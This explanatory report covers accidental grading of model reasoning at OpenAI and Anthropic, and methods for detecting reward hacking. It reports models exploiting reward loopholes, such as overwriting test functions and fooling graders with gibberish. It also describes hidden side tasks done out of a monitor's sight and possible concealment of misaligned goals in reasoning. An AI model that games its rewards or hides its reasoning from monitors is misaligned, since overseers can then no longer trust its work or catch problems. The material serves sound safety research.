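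Yu and colleagues found that small models trained with outcome rewards hardly used their working on many tasks, which weakens the second part of the argument. OpenAI also lists ways reinforcement learning could make working less informative even if no one grades it. A length limit rewards the model for writing less. A model may learn to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in low-scoring answers. Random noise in the updates could also cause the working to drift.

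To measure this, OpenAI built 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. Some introduce a change, such as a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the working why the model's behaviour changed. Others use problems with few possible solution methods and check whether the monitor can identify the one the model used. A third group tests whether the monitor can predict a property of the output, such as whether the model exploited the reward.

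In two of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. OpenAI points out that these are only two runs and that much larger ones could still reduce monitorability. The result supports the claim that the working stays useful to a monitor when training doesn't grade it, but the runs didn't test whether grading would have destroyed that usefulness.

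OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used a hint. A monitor got more information from the replies and the working behind them than from the replies alone. This fits the idea that models reveal more in text that isn't graded during training, but the monitor also had more text to judge from.

### OpenAI's accidental grading

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded some of its models' working during reinforcement learning. Language models that scored responses had received the working as well as the answer. OpenAI found the error after building an automatic check for this and running it on past training.

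OpenAI showed a draft of its disclosure to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood's published assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the responses used to train GPT-5.4 Thinking. It is unclear whether that percentage covers all the reinforcement learning or only part of it.

OpenAI ran several tests to find out whether the error had mattered:

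- It compared graders that could see the working with graders that couldn't. They agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see the working and had slightly different instructions.
- It measured monitorability over the affected stages of training and found little change. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on the score, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
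- It ran experiments that graded the working on purpose. All but one involved more graded samples than any of the released models, and the properties it examined, such as how confident the working sounded, didn't change substantially.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that the error was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. But he tentatively estimated a 3% chance that the grading had taught the models not to mention misaligned goals or other worrying things in their working.

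The tests could miss such an effect. Two graders with different instructions might disagree 3% of the time, so a comparison with them can't exclude a 1% effect from the grader seeing the working. Redwood Research describes a hypothetical case in which the model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected responses and the grader lowers the score of only those responses. The model would learn to stop mentioning it, but the rest of its working and its monitorability score would stay the same. OpenAI's staff considered this case unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

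In that case, the penalty would apply to 1.5% × 0.1% of responses, or 1.5 in 100,000. The review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. The reviewer guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. The penalised responses would then contain about 150 million tokens, roughly as many as 60 training steps of 512 responses with 5,000 tokens each. Sixty steps is a short run, but every penalised response would push the model in the same direction.

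The effect is harder to assess when the working has a weak influence on every score. Redwood Research assumes that the effect is proportional. If the working accounts for a ten-thousandth of the spread in rewards, training on 10,000 responses would change the working about as much as training on one response graded entirely on its working. This estimate is reasonable for the simplest algorithms, but under GRPO it would fail for any group of responses whose scores were otherwise tied, because even a tiny difference then counts as much as a large one.

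OpenAI's deliberate experiments partly answer this worry, but the property that matters most here may change at a different rate from the ones they tested. A model could stop occasionally mentioning a misaligned goal long before the general tone of its working changes. Redwood Research asked for experiments on properties of that kind, and for a direct measure of how much seeing the working changed the grader's scores relative to their normal spread.

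The reviewer also considered how much the conclusion depends on trusting OpenAI. The disclosure looks very reasonable if the undisclosed details are favourable, but it wouldn't convince someone who suspected OpenAI of choosing which evidence to publish.

### Anthropic's errors

Anthropic had reported a similar error in its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a limited number of customers. In about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes, the code that calculated the reward had access to the model's working. In some cases that code included preference models, which predict how much people would like a response. The error occurred only in office work, tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

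Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier cases. Together with OpenAI's error, the known cases are these:

| Model | Share exposed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Not given | Unclear priorities about whether to avoid it |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01%, near the end of training | Technical error |
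| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | About 8% for Mythos Preview | A separate technical error |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | A grader that could see the working |

The shares measure exposure, which doesn't always lead to a penalty. A program that receives the whole response but checks only the final number would ignore the working, while a preference model could respond to any part of it. Anthropic expects that the error put some pressure on the working but doesn't know whether it significantly affected the model.

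Anthropic's tests of secrecy gave mixed results. In SHADE-Arena, a model must carry out a hidden task alongside its main one without a monitor noticing. When the models wrote long working, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. On a similar internal test, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than earlier models, depending on the setting. It was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret over a long conversation.

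The rise on SHADE-Arena could come from the exposed working or from the model's greater general ability. Comparing Mythos Preview with its predecessor, Opus 4.6, can't show which, because Opus 4.6 had the same error.

Anthropic also replaced the model's working on maths problems with a paraphrase and found that accuracy didn't fall, so the model evidently wasn't storing information in the exact wording. But a paraphrase of incomplete working is also incomplete, so the test can't detect omissions.

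Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's shown working is a complete account of its reasoning. But it argues that if the working doesn't mention a topic, the model is probably not reasoning about that topic in a long chain of steps, because it would have to write down each result to use it in the next step. A model could still do something simple without mentioning it.

Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview benefits slightly from filler such as "1 2 3" in place of its own working, because each extra token allows more computation. This computation must run almost entirely in parallel and is much weaker than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Rewarding filler in a model like this could therefore raise accuracy slightly, even though readers would learn nothing from the filler.

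### How hard the errors were to find

Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after the first error in Opus 4.6. It suggests that someone who knew what to look for and checked 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have found the later error. That error affected 8% of episodes, so a random sample of 100 would have a 99.98% chance of including at least one affected episode. The earlier error affected 0.01% of episodes, which lowers the chance to 1%, so finding it would have needed a different check.

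Redwood estimates that noticing the 8% error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours, and that setting up a process to catch most such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It describes its account of what happened inside Anthropic as speculative. It notes that Anthropic's safety case didn't rely much on monitoring the models' shown working, so these errors may not be typical of how carefully the company handles the measures it does rely on.

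Redwood's broader concern is that training may accidentally optimise a model to pass the evaluations companies use to decide whether it is safe, and those evaluations then lose their value. Accidentally exposing a model's working to the reward is one example. As companies hand more of the development work to AI systems, fewer people will be looking for such errors.

### Whether a ban on grading is enough

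Training can still influence a model's working when the reward code doesn't use it. Anthropic starts training each model on transcripts from earlier Claude models. Some of the earliest models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their working, and later models may have learned to do the same from the transcripts. The part of Mythos Preview's response that users see also sometimes contains text that resembles its private working. If training makes that text more pleasant to read, the private working may change in the same way.

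Redwood Research thinks it very plausible that such influences matter more than OpenAI's accidental grading did, so it warns staff and campaigners against focusing too much on the ban. It had made a similar argument about Anthropic, guessing that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into the working than OpenAI's do, and that accidental grading wasn't the main reason. Redwood expects grading mainly to make a model write down unnecessary reasoning less often, and to have less effect on reasoning the model must write down to complete a task.

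Some results also support rewarding certain properties of the working. Yu and colleagues improved small models' working by rewarding them when the answer depended on it or when a second model could recover the answer from it. DeepSeek's language reward made the working easier to read but slightly reduced performance. These rewards depend on whether the working is used, complete or readable, and none directly penalises a model for revealing an unwelcome intention.

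That difference may not fully protect the working. A model could satisfy all three rules and still omit an unwelcome reason for its answer, and none of the rules would encourage it to include one. The experiments also used small models and tasks that gave them little to hide. OpenAI's policy is the more cautious choice for a developer that wants to use the working to spot problems. A developer that mainly wants readable solutions takes less risk by grading them.

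### Judging a reward from a single run

DeepSeek showed with one run that a reward could rise while programming ability fell, and Anthropic could count from its records the episodes in which the reward code had access to the model's working. Finding out what that access changed requires another run that is identical except that the reward code doesn't have it.

DeepSeek's test of the language reward was a comparison of this kind, though on a much smaller model. Among released models, OpenAI's repeat of GPT-5.4 Instant comes closest to such a comparison, but one repeat may not be enough. When OpenAI trained a series of models of different sizes, once each, the medium one didn't fit the trend in monitorability, and OpenAI couldn't tell whether this was just variation between runs.

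Each of OpenAI's evaluations tests one aspect of the working, so two models could get the same score even if only one had stopped mentioning something the evaluations don't cover.

People outside the company have even less evidence. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' working free of this pressure, citing examples in which the older model o3 openly said it intended to misbehave. Those examples couldn't have revealed a faulty grader in the training of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI found by scanning its own training runs.

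## How designers test a reward rule and catch unintended incentives

OpenAI's automatic check found the faulty grader in past training runs. Designers can find many mistakes in a reward rule earlier, some before any training. Suppose a designer proposes a reward of 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.2 for any response with reasoning inside thinking tags.

### Scoring made-up responses before training

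The cheapest test is to write some responses by hand, including bad ones, and run them through the reward code.

| Response to 17 × 24 | Reward | Change it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct working in tags, then 408 | 1.2 | None |
| Empty tags, then 408 | 1.2 | Require text inside the tags |
| "Let me think carefully" in tags, then 408 | 1.2 | Test whether the answer depends on the working |
| "I need to multiply 17 by 24" in tags, then 408 | 1.2 | Ignore text that repeats the question |
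| 408, then correct working in tags | 1.2 | Require the tags to come first |
| Working in tags, then 398 | 0.2 | Give the bonus only for correct answers |
| Correct working in tags, then "four hundred and eight" | 0.2 | Accept equivalent answers |

The first five responses all earn 1.2, although the designer wants only the first. A few lines of code can check for empty tags and for the tags' position, but a model can easily get around the position check by writing 408 as the first word inside the tags and adding the arithmetic afterwards. Filler is even harder to exclude, and giving the bonus only for correct answers doesn't help when the answer is right. If the rule also scored each step, the designer should test a response that repeats a good step ten times, because summed scores rewarded such padding until researchers introduced Clip, Delta and minimum-based credit.

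*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) automates this kind of test. A program generates right and wrong responses, scores each with a loose checker and a strict one, and lists those that only the loose one accepts. The loosest maths checker accepted any response whose first number was right, and it passed 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 28. Rejecting responses with contradictory final answers removed none of the 28, but tightening the numerical tolerance removed them all. These comparisons show the designer which fix removes which error, at least for the errors in the test set.

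A test set also needs correct responses. Ray tried an open-source checker on 80 faulty tool calls, and it accepted none of them. But it had failed to read any of the 80, so it might have rejected correct calls in the same layout too. In another test, math-verify, a widely used maths checker, accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses, while a stricter checker accepted none. Both accepted all 40 correct responses, so the stricter checker's total fell from 50 acceptances to 40 only because it rejected the ten wrong responses, though Ray treats this fall as one of the drawbacks of strictness.

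A strict checker can still reject correct answers when it grades real responses, which vary more. *TinyV* (2025) examined responses that a rule-based checker had marked wrong in a large maths dataset and found that 38.5% of them were right. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, tests its checker for both kinds of error by altering correct answers, some in ways that keep them correct and some in ways that make them wrong. For 17 × 24, one could change 408 to 408.0, which should pass, and to 480, which shouldn't.

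If the grader is a language model, the designer should also test it with responses meant to confuse it. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tried 13 kinds, including gibberish, single symbols and opening sentences that assert the answer is correct. Training a small model to compare answers with the reference had made it more accurate on ordinary responses, so a designer who measured only that accuracy would have picked the trained grader. But the share of assertive openings that fooled it rose from 21.7% to 35.0% after training.

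Some loopholes do more damage than others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment on arithmetic problems in which the reward rule accepted wrong answers if they contained a particular word. When the word was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the loophole. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a loophole that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much the word raised the reward and how often the model already used it.

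A designer can estimate the second factor by sampling 1,000 responses from the untrained model and counting how many use each trick in the table. Even a trick that appears in one of every 1,000 responses would occur about once every two steps in a run that samples 512 responses per step.

### Control runs

If a designer fixes the obvious faults, trains a model with the revised rule, and sees accuracy rise from 50% to 60%, the bonus may have contributed nothing to the gain. Four kinds of control run test other explanations.

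| Control run | Result that would undermine the bonus | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | Accuracy also reaches 60% | Rewarding answers was enough |
| Bonus given at random | Accuracy also reaches 60% | Breaking ties or adding noise was enough |
| Another model family | Accuracy stays at 50% | The bonus brought out a habit of the first model |
| Same rule, new random seeds | Accuracy ranges from 48% to 61% | The first run was lucky |

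The run without a bonus should use the same problems, number of steps and length limit, because a length limit alone can change how a model writes. The random bonus should go to the same share of responses as the real one at each stage of training. Otherwise, once every response has tags and the real bonus no longer has any effect, the random bonus would keep adding noise.

A designer can also randomise the whole reward, as Shao and colleagues did. Gupta and Joshi explain what to expect with a quantity that measures how much information a reward carries:

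$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

Here $\rho^{+}$ is the share of wrong answers that the rule accepts and $\rho^{-}$ is the share of right answers that it rejects. If errors are otherwise random, the average push towards correct answers is proportional to $J$. A coin flip accepts half the wrong answers and rejects half the right ones, so $J$ is 0. Qwen2.5-Math still improved when its rewards were assigned this way.

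Testing on a second model family matters because the same formula can fail to predict how a model responds to reward errors. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment that reversed the reward on 40% of problems, which makes $J$ 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although $J$ was then 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning.

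Repeating the training with new seeds matters most when runs end in very different ways. In another experiment in the survey, a model trained against a yes-or-no judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly into writing nothing. If half of all runs collapse, a designer who trains once has a 50% chance of missing the problem. Three runs reduce that chance to 12.5%, and five reduce it to about 3%. If only a quarter of runs go wrong, a designer who does three runs will still miss it 42% of the time.

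### What to log during training

The total reward can rise for good or bad reasons, so the designer should record the answer reward and the tag bonus separately. The program should also track lenient accuracy, which ignores format. These invented figures show a training run going wrong.

| Step | Total reward | From answers | From tags | Accuracy ignoring format | Typical length of working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
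| 0 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 45% | 180 tokens |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 46% | 170 tokens |
| 200 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 41% | 40 tokens |

Over the first 100 steps, the total rises by 0.22, but accuracy ignoring format rises by only one point. The model has mostly learned how to lay out its responses, which is harmless. Over the next 100 steps, the total rises again while accuracy falls by five points and the working shrinks to a few words. The model is now earning the bonus with working that is close to filler. If the program logged only the total, the designer would see a rising curve and no sign of the problem.

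The reward for answers can also be misleading if the grader has a weakness. At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 training problems and had GPT-4o, which played no part in the training, grade the model's responses. When the reward came from their trained grader, it stayed close to GPT-4o's score for about 450 steps. Then the reward rose sharply above GPT-4o's score, which fell steeply towards the end. The model had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish.

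The test results for this run don't show the problem clearly because Huang and colleagues report the best checkpoint, which hides a later collapse. That checkpoint averaged 55.6% on six benchmarks, slightly above the 55.0% for a run graded by rules alone. An outside grader can also make mistakes. GPT-4o sometimes accepts empty responses, so the designer should also read a sample of the responses.

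Length and repetition are easy to track but don't reveal every hack. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained matching models with and without a loophole in the reward. The length of the working and the divergence from the starting model changed in similar ways in both, although only the model with the loophole was hacking.

Logging frequency also matters. The PURE run with doubled step scores collapsed within five steps of the first repetitive responses, so a designer who checked every 50 steps would have noticed the problem too late.

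### Cutting the working short

Filler that leads to a correct answer is hard to detect from reward curves. Wang and colleagues' TRACE method looks for it by testing how early in its working a model can earn the reward. They reason that a model exploits a loophole when doing so is easier than solving the problem, so a model that exploits one should need little of its working to earn the reward.

The program cuts off a response's working at several points, closes the thinking section each time, and makes the model answer immediately. For maths, it draws five answers at each point and records the share that earn the reward. The response's score is the area under the curve of that share, plotted from the start of the working to the end.

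| Share of working kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that needs its working | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Model that takes a shortcut | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

TRACE counts a response as a likely hack if it scores above the average for the model before reinforcement learning. Causal importance also uses interrupted working, but it tracks the probability of the original answer rather than the reward.

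That difference matters for one of the loopholes Wang and colleagues planted, a rule that accepted any negative number as correct. Some models learned to work through a problem normally and then add a minus sign to the answer. A reader of the full working would see ordinary maths. But when these models were interrupted, even at the start of their working, they gave negative numbers, which earned the reward even when they differed from the final answer. In the other maths loophole, the correct answer appeared before the question, as if it were the problem number.

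Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with a monitor, a language model that read the full working. The monitor had 72 billion parameters for maths and 32 billion for code. They measured both methods by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method flags most hacks and raises few false alarms. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with answers leaked in its prompts, TRACE scored close to 1.0 in maths, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. In code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1.

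The researchers also tried to discover a loophole without knowing what it was. They sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare them, and it identified the leaked answers. However, in the prompt printed in their appendix, they tell the model that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question, so the result is weak evidence that the method can find an unknown loophole.

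TRACE can raise false alarms on problems that don't need much working. A model that knows 17 × 24 will answer 408 wherever its working is cut off, so its score will be close to 1 even though it hasn't exploited anything. Wang and colleagues also mention multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, where a model can guess from a few options. These alarms are still useful to a designer who is rewarding working, because they show that the bonus is going to text the model didn't need.

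Longer working also raises the score. Suppose a model reaches its answer after 200 tokens. If it stops at 250, the answer becomes available 80% of the way through and the score is about 0.2. If training teaches it to keep checking until 1,000 tokens, the answer becomes available 20% of the way through and the score is about 0.8, even though it solves the problem as honestly as before. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring this inflation on clean problems and adjusting the threshold.

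The method can also miss hacks. If the starting model already exploits a loophole, its average score is high, which makes the threshold too lenient. In one coding experiment, the smallest model stopped writing any working, so the method had nothing to cut. Wang and colleagues also expect that if a designer penalised high scores during training, the model would learn to reveal the hack only after its full working.

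### Committing to an answer too early

TRACE needs the reward rule to grade every interrupted answer, and drawing several answers at each cut is slow. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, avoid both by measuring how certain the model is of its answer, whether or not that answer is correct. After each step of the working, their program makes the model begin its answer and looks at the probabilities $p_i$ of all the possible next tokens:

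$$C = \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

$C$ is the negative of the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the model puts all its probability on one token, $C$ is 0. If it splits the probability equally among ten tokens, $C$ is about −2.3. Zhang and colleagues take the area under the curve of $C$ and call a high early value premature answer commitment.

The tests covered three kinds of shortcut. In the first, the prompt stated that a Stanford professor thinks a certain answer is right. In the second, the prompt contained the answer without comment, and training taught the model to use it. In the third, the reward rule wrongly accepted any multiple of 5 for maths problems and any response containing the digit 2 for coding problems. The table gives F1 for Qwen2.5-3B, with GPT-4o as the reader.

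| Task and shortcut | Reader | TRACE | Early commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, professor's opinion | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Maths, answer in the prompt | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Maths, faulty reward | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Code, professor's opinion | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Code, answer in the prompt | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Code, faulty reward | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The new measure did about as well as TRACE in maths and somewhat better in code, and it took 0.35 seconds per maths problem, compared with 3.82 for TRACE. Both were less accurate in code than in maths, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to longer answers. Their measure looks only at the first token of the answer, and a model can predict the start of a long answer with high confidence before it has worked out the rest.

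Zhang and colleagues also asked the model whether its answer would pass the check. In five of the six settings, its replies were worse than chance at distinguishing shortcuts from honest reasoning, because the models usually reported less confidence when they had taken a shortcut.

The scores for the two interruption methods probably overstate how well they would work on an unknown hack. Zhang and colleagues chose each method's threshold to give the best F1 on a set of labelled examples, but a designer who doesn't know the hack won't have such labels. On easy problems, early commitment can also raise the same false alarms as TRACE.

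### Penalising or discarding flagged responses

The best response to a known loophole is to repair the rule. If a designer can detect a hack but cannot close the loophole, they can subtract points from the responses that the detector flags or leave those responses out of the training update.

In a benchmark on Qwen3-4B, the model wrote programs for medium and hard LeetCode problems, and a loophole let it replace the function that tested its code. Before training, it tried this in 0.09% of responses. It discovered the trick after 80 to 100 steps of GRPO, and without any intervention, about 79% of its responses were hacks by the end of training.

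With a perfect detector, penalising hacks reduced hacking to about zero, and discarding them reduced it to 0.9%. Discarding removed the successful hacks but left in correct programs that also replaced the test function, so training still reinforced part of the behaviour.

With less accurate detectors, penalties prevented hacks better than discarding responses did, but they harmed learning more because they also punished honest programs. At the same detector accuracy, the model did 2.3 percentage points better on the coding task with discarding than with penalties (confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). Hacking exceeded 20% in four runs that discarded responses and in one that used penalties.

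The failure under penalties was partly a matter of arithmetic. A program that passed earned 3 points, and the right format earned another 0.5. The penalty took away the 3 points, and the detector was right 90% of the time. A hack therefore earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, while an honest program that failed earned 0.5. For the penalty to make hacking worse than honest failure, it must satisfy

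$$P > \frac{g}{d}$$

where $g$ is the gain from a hack that the detector misses and $d$ is the share of hacks it catches. Here $P$ would have to be more than 3.33 points. A larger penalty also does more damage whenever the detector flags an honest program.

A detector's overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well it prevented hacking. The researchers trained a probe on the model's internal activity. It was right only 80% of the time during training, but penalties based on it prevented hacking in every run, while a simulated detector with 90% accuracy allowed an average hacking rate of 15%. The probe may have made most of its mistakes by flagging honest programs, which doesn't help a hack succeed. A language model used as a judge fell to about 50% accuracy but still caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks, and penalties based on it gave some protection.

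The researchers also tried changing the prompt during training to present the hack as acceptable, hoping the model wouldn't carry the behaviour over to ordinary prompts. This only partly reduced hacking. Some runs ended with little hacking, but others ended with almost as much as runs with the original prompt. The prompt that reduced hacking most also lowered coding performance most.

In most of the benchmark's runs, hacking was either fully prevented or ended up between 40% and 60%. The 15% average came from three runs, and hacking occurred in only one of them, so the rate in that run must have been about 45%. A designer who did only one run could easily have concluded that the penalty worked perfectly or that it barely worked. In runs where hacking occurred, the detector's accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. The model may have been learning to evade the detector, for example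 by writing longer responses, but there were too few runs to be sure.

### Different results from the same model family

*Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports the opposite difficulty. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole to study hacking, but Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for loopholes. The group scored each response with an exploitable checker and a secure one and tracked the difference between the scores. That difference grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and much of it came from genuine attempts with bugs that the exploitable checker had missed.

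EleutherAI then trained models to imitate examples of 13 kinds of hack and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for loopholes, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B each exploited about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% and Qwen3 less than 5%. A designer who tested a rule only on Qwen3, without that instruction, could have wrongly concluded that the rule was sound.

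But the model family isn't the whole explanation, since Qwen3-4B learned to replace the test function within 100 steps. That benchmark had the same loophole in every problem, so each success reinforced the same trick. EleutherAI used problems with many different loopholes, and it suspects that Qwen3 models don't readily carry a tendency to hack from one problem to another. Its result therefore offers little reassurance to a designer whose training data contains a single consistent flaw.

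### Hacks that nobody looked for

Each of these tests depends on a guess about what a hack would look like. Hand-made responses cover only the tricks someone thought of. Truncation exposes a model that can answer early, but not one that reasons properly until the last step and then does something the designer didn't want. An outside grader helps only if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the grader used in training.

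Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, compare unknown hacks to undiscovered software vulnerabilities. They argue against relying on a fixed list of known hacks, because developers would then optimise their detectors for hacks already found. They propose training models to invent new exploits instead. This widens the search, but it can find only exploits that the attacking model is able to invent.

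A known loophole can also go unexploited until a stronger model is trained. Huang and colleagues' small grader, before its extra training, accepted single symbols and similar empty answers 23.6% of the time, yet the model they trained against it never learned to exploit this. They suspect the model wasn't strong enough. A larger model or a longer run might have learned to do so, so a rule that passed every test on a 7-billion-parameter model would need testing again at full scale.

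Tests on made-up responses become less informative as the designer revises the rule to pass them. If a rule fails on empty tags, the designer adds a check for them, and the rule then passes because of that check. After several rounds, a perfect score on the original set is poor evidence that the rule handles other responses correctly. Someone who hasn't seen the rule's code can write a fresh set before the final run.
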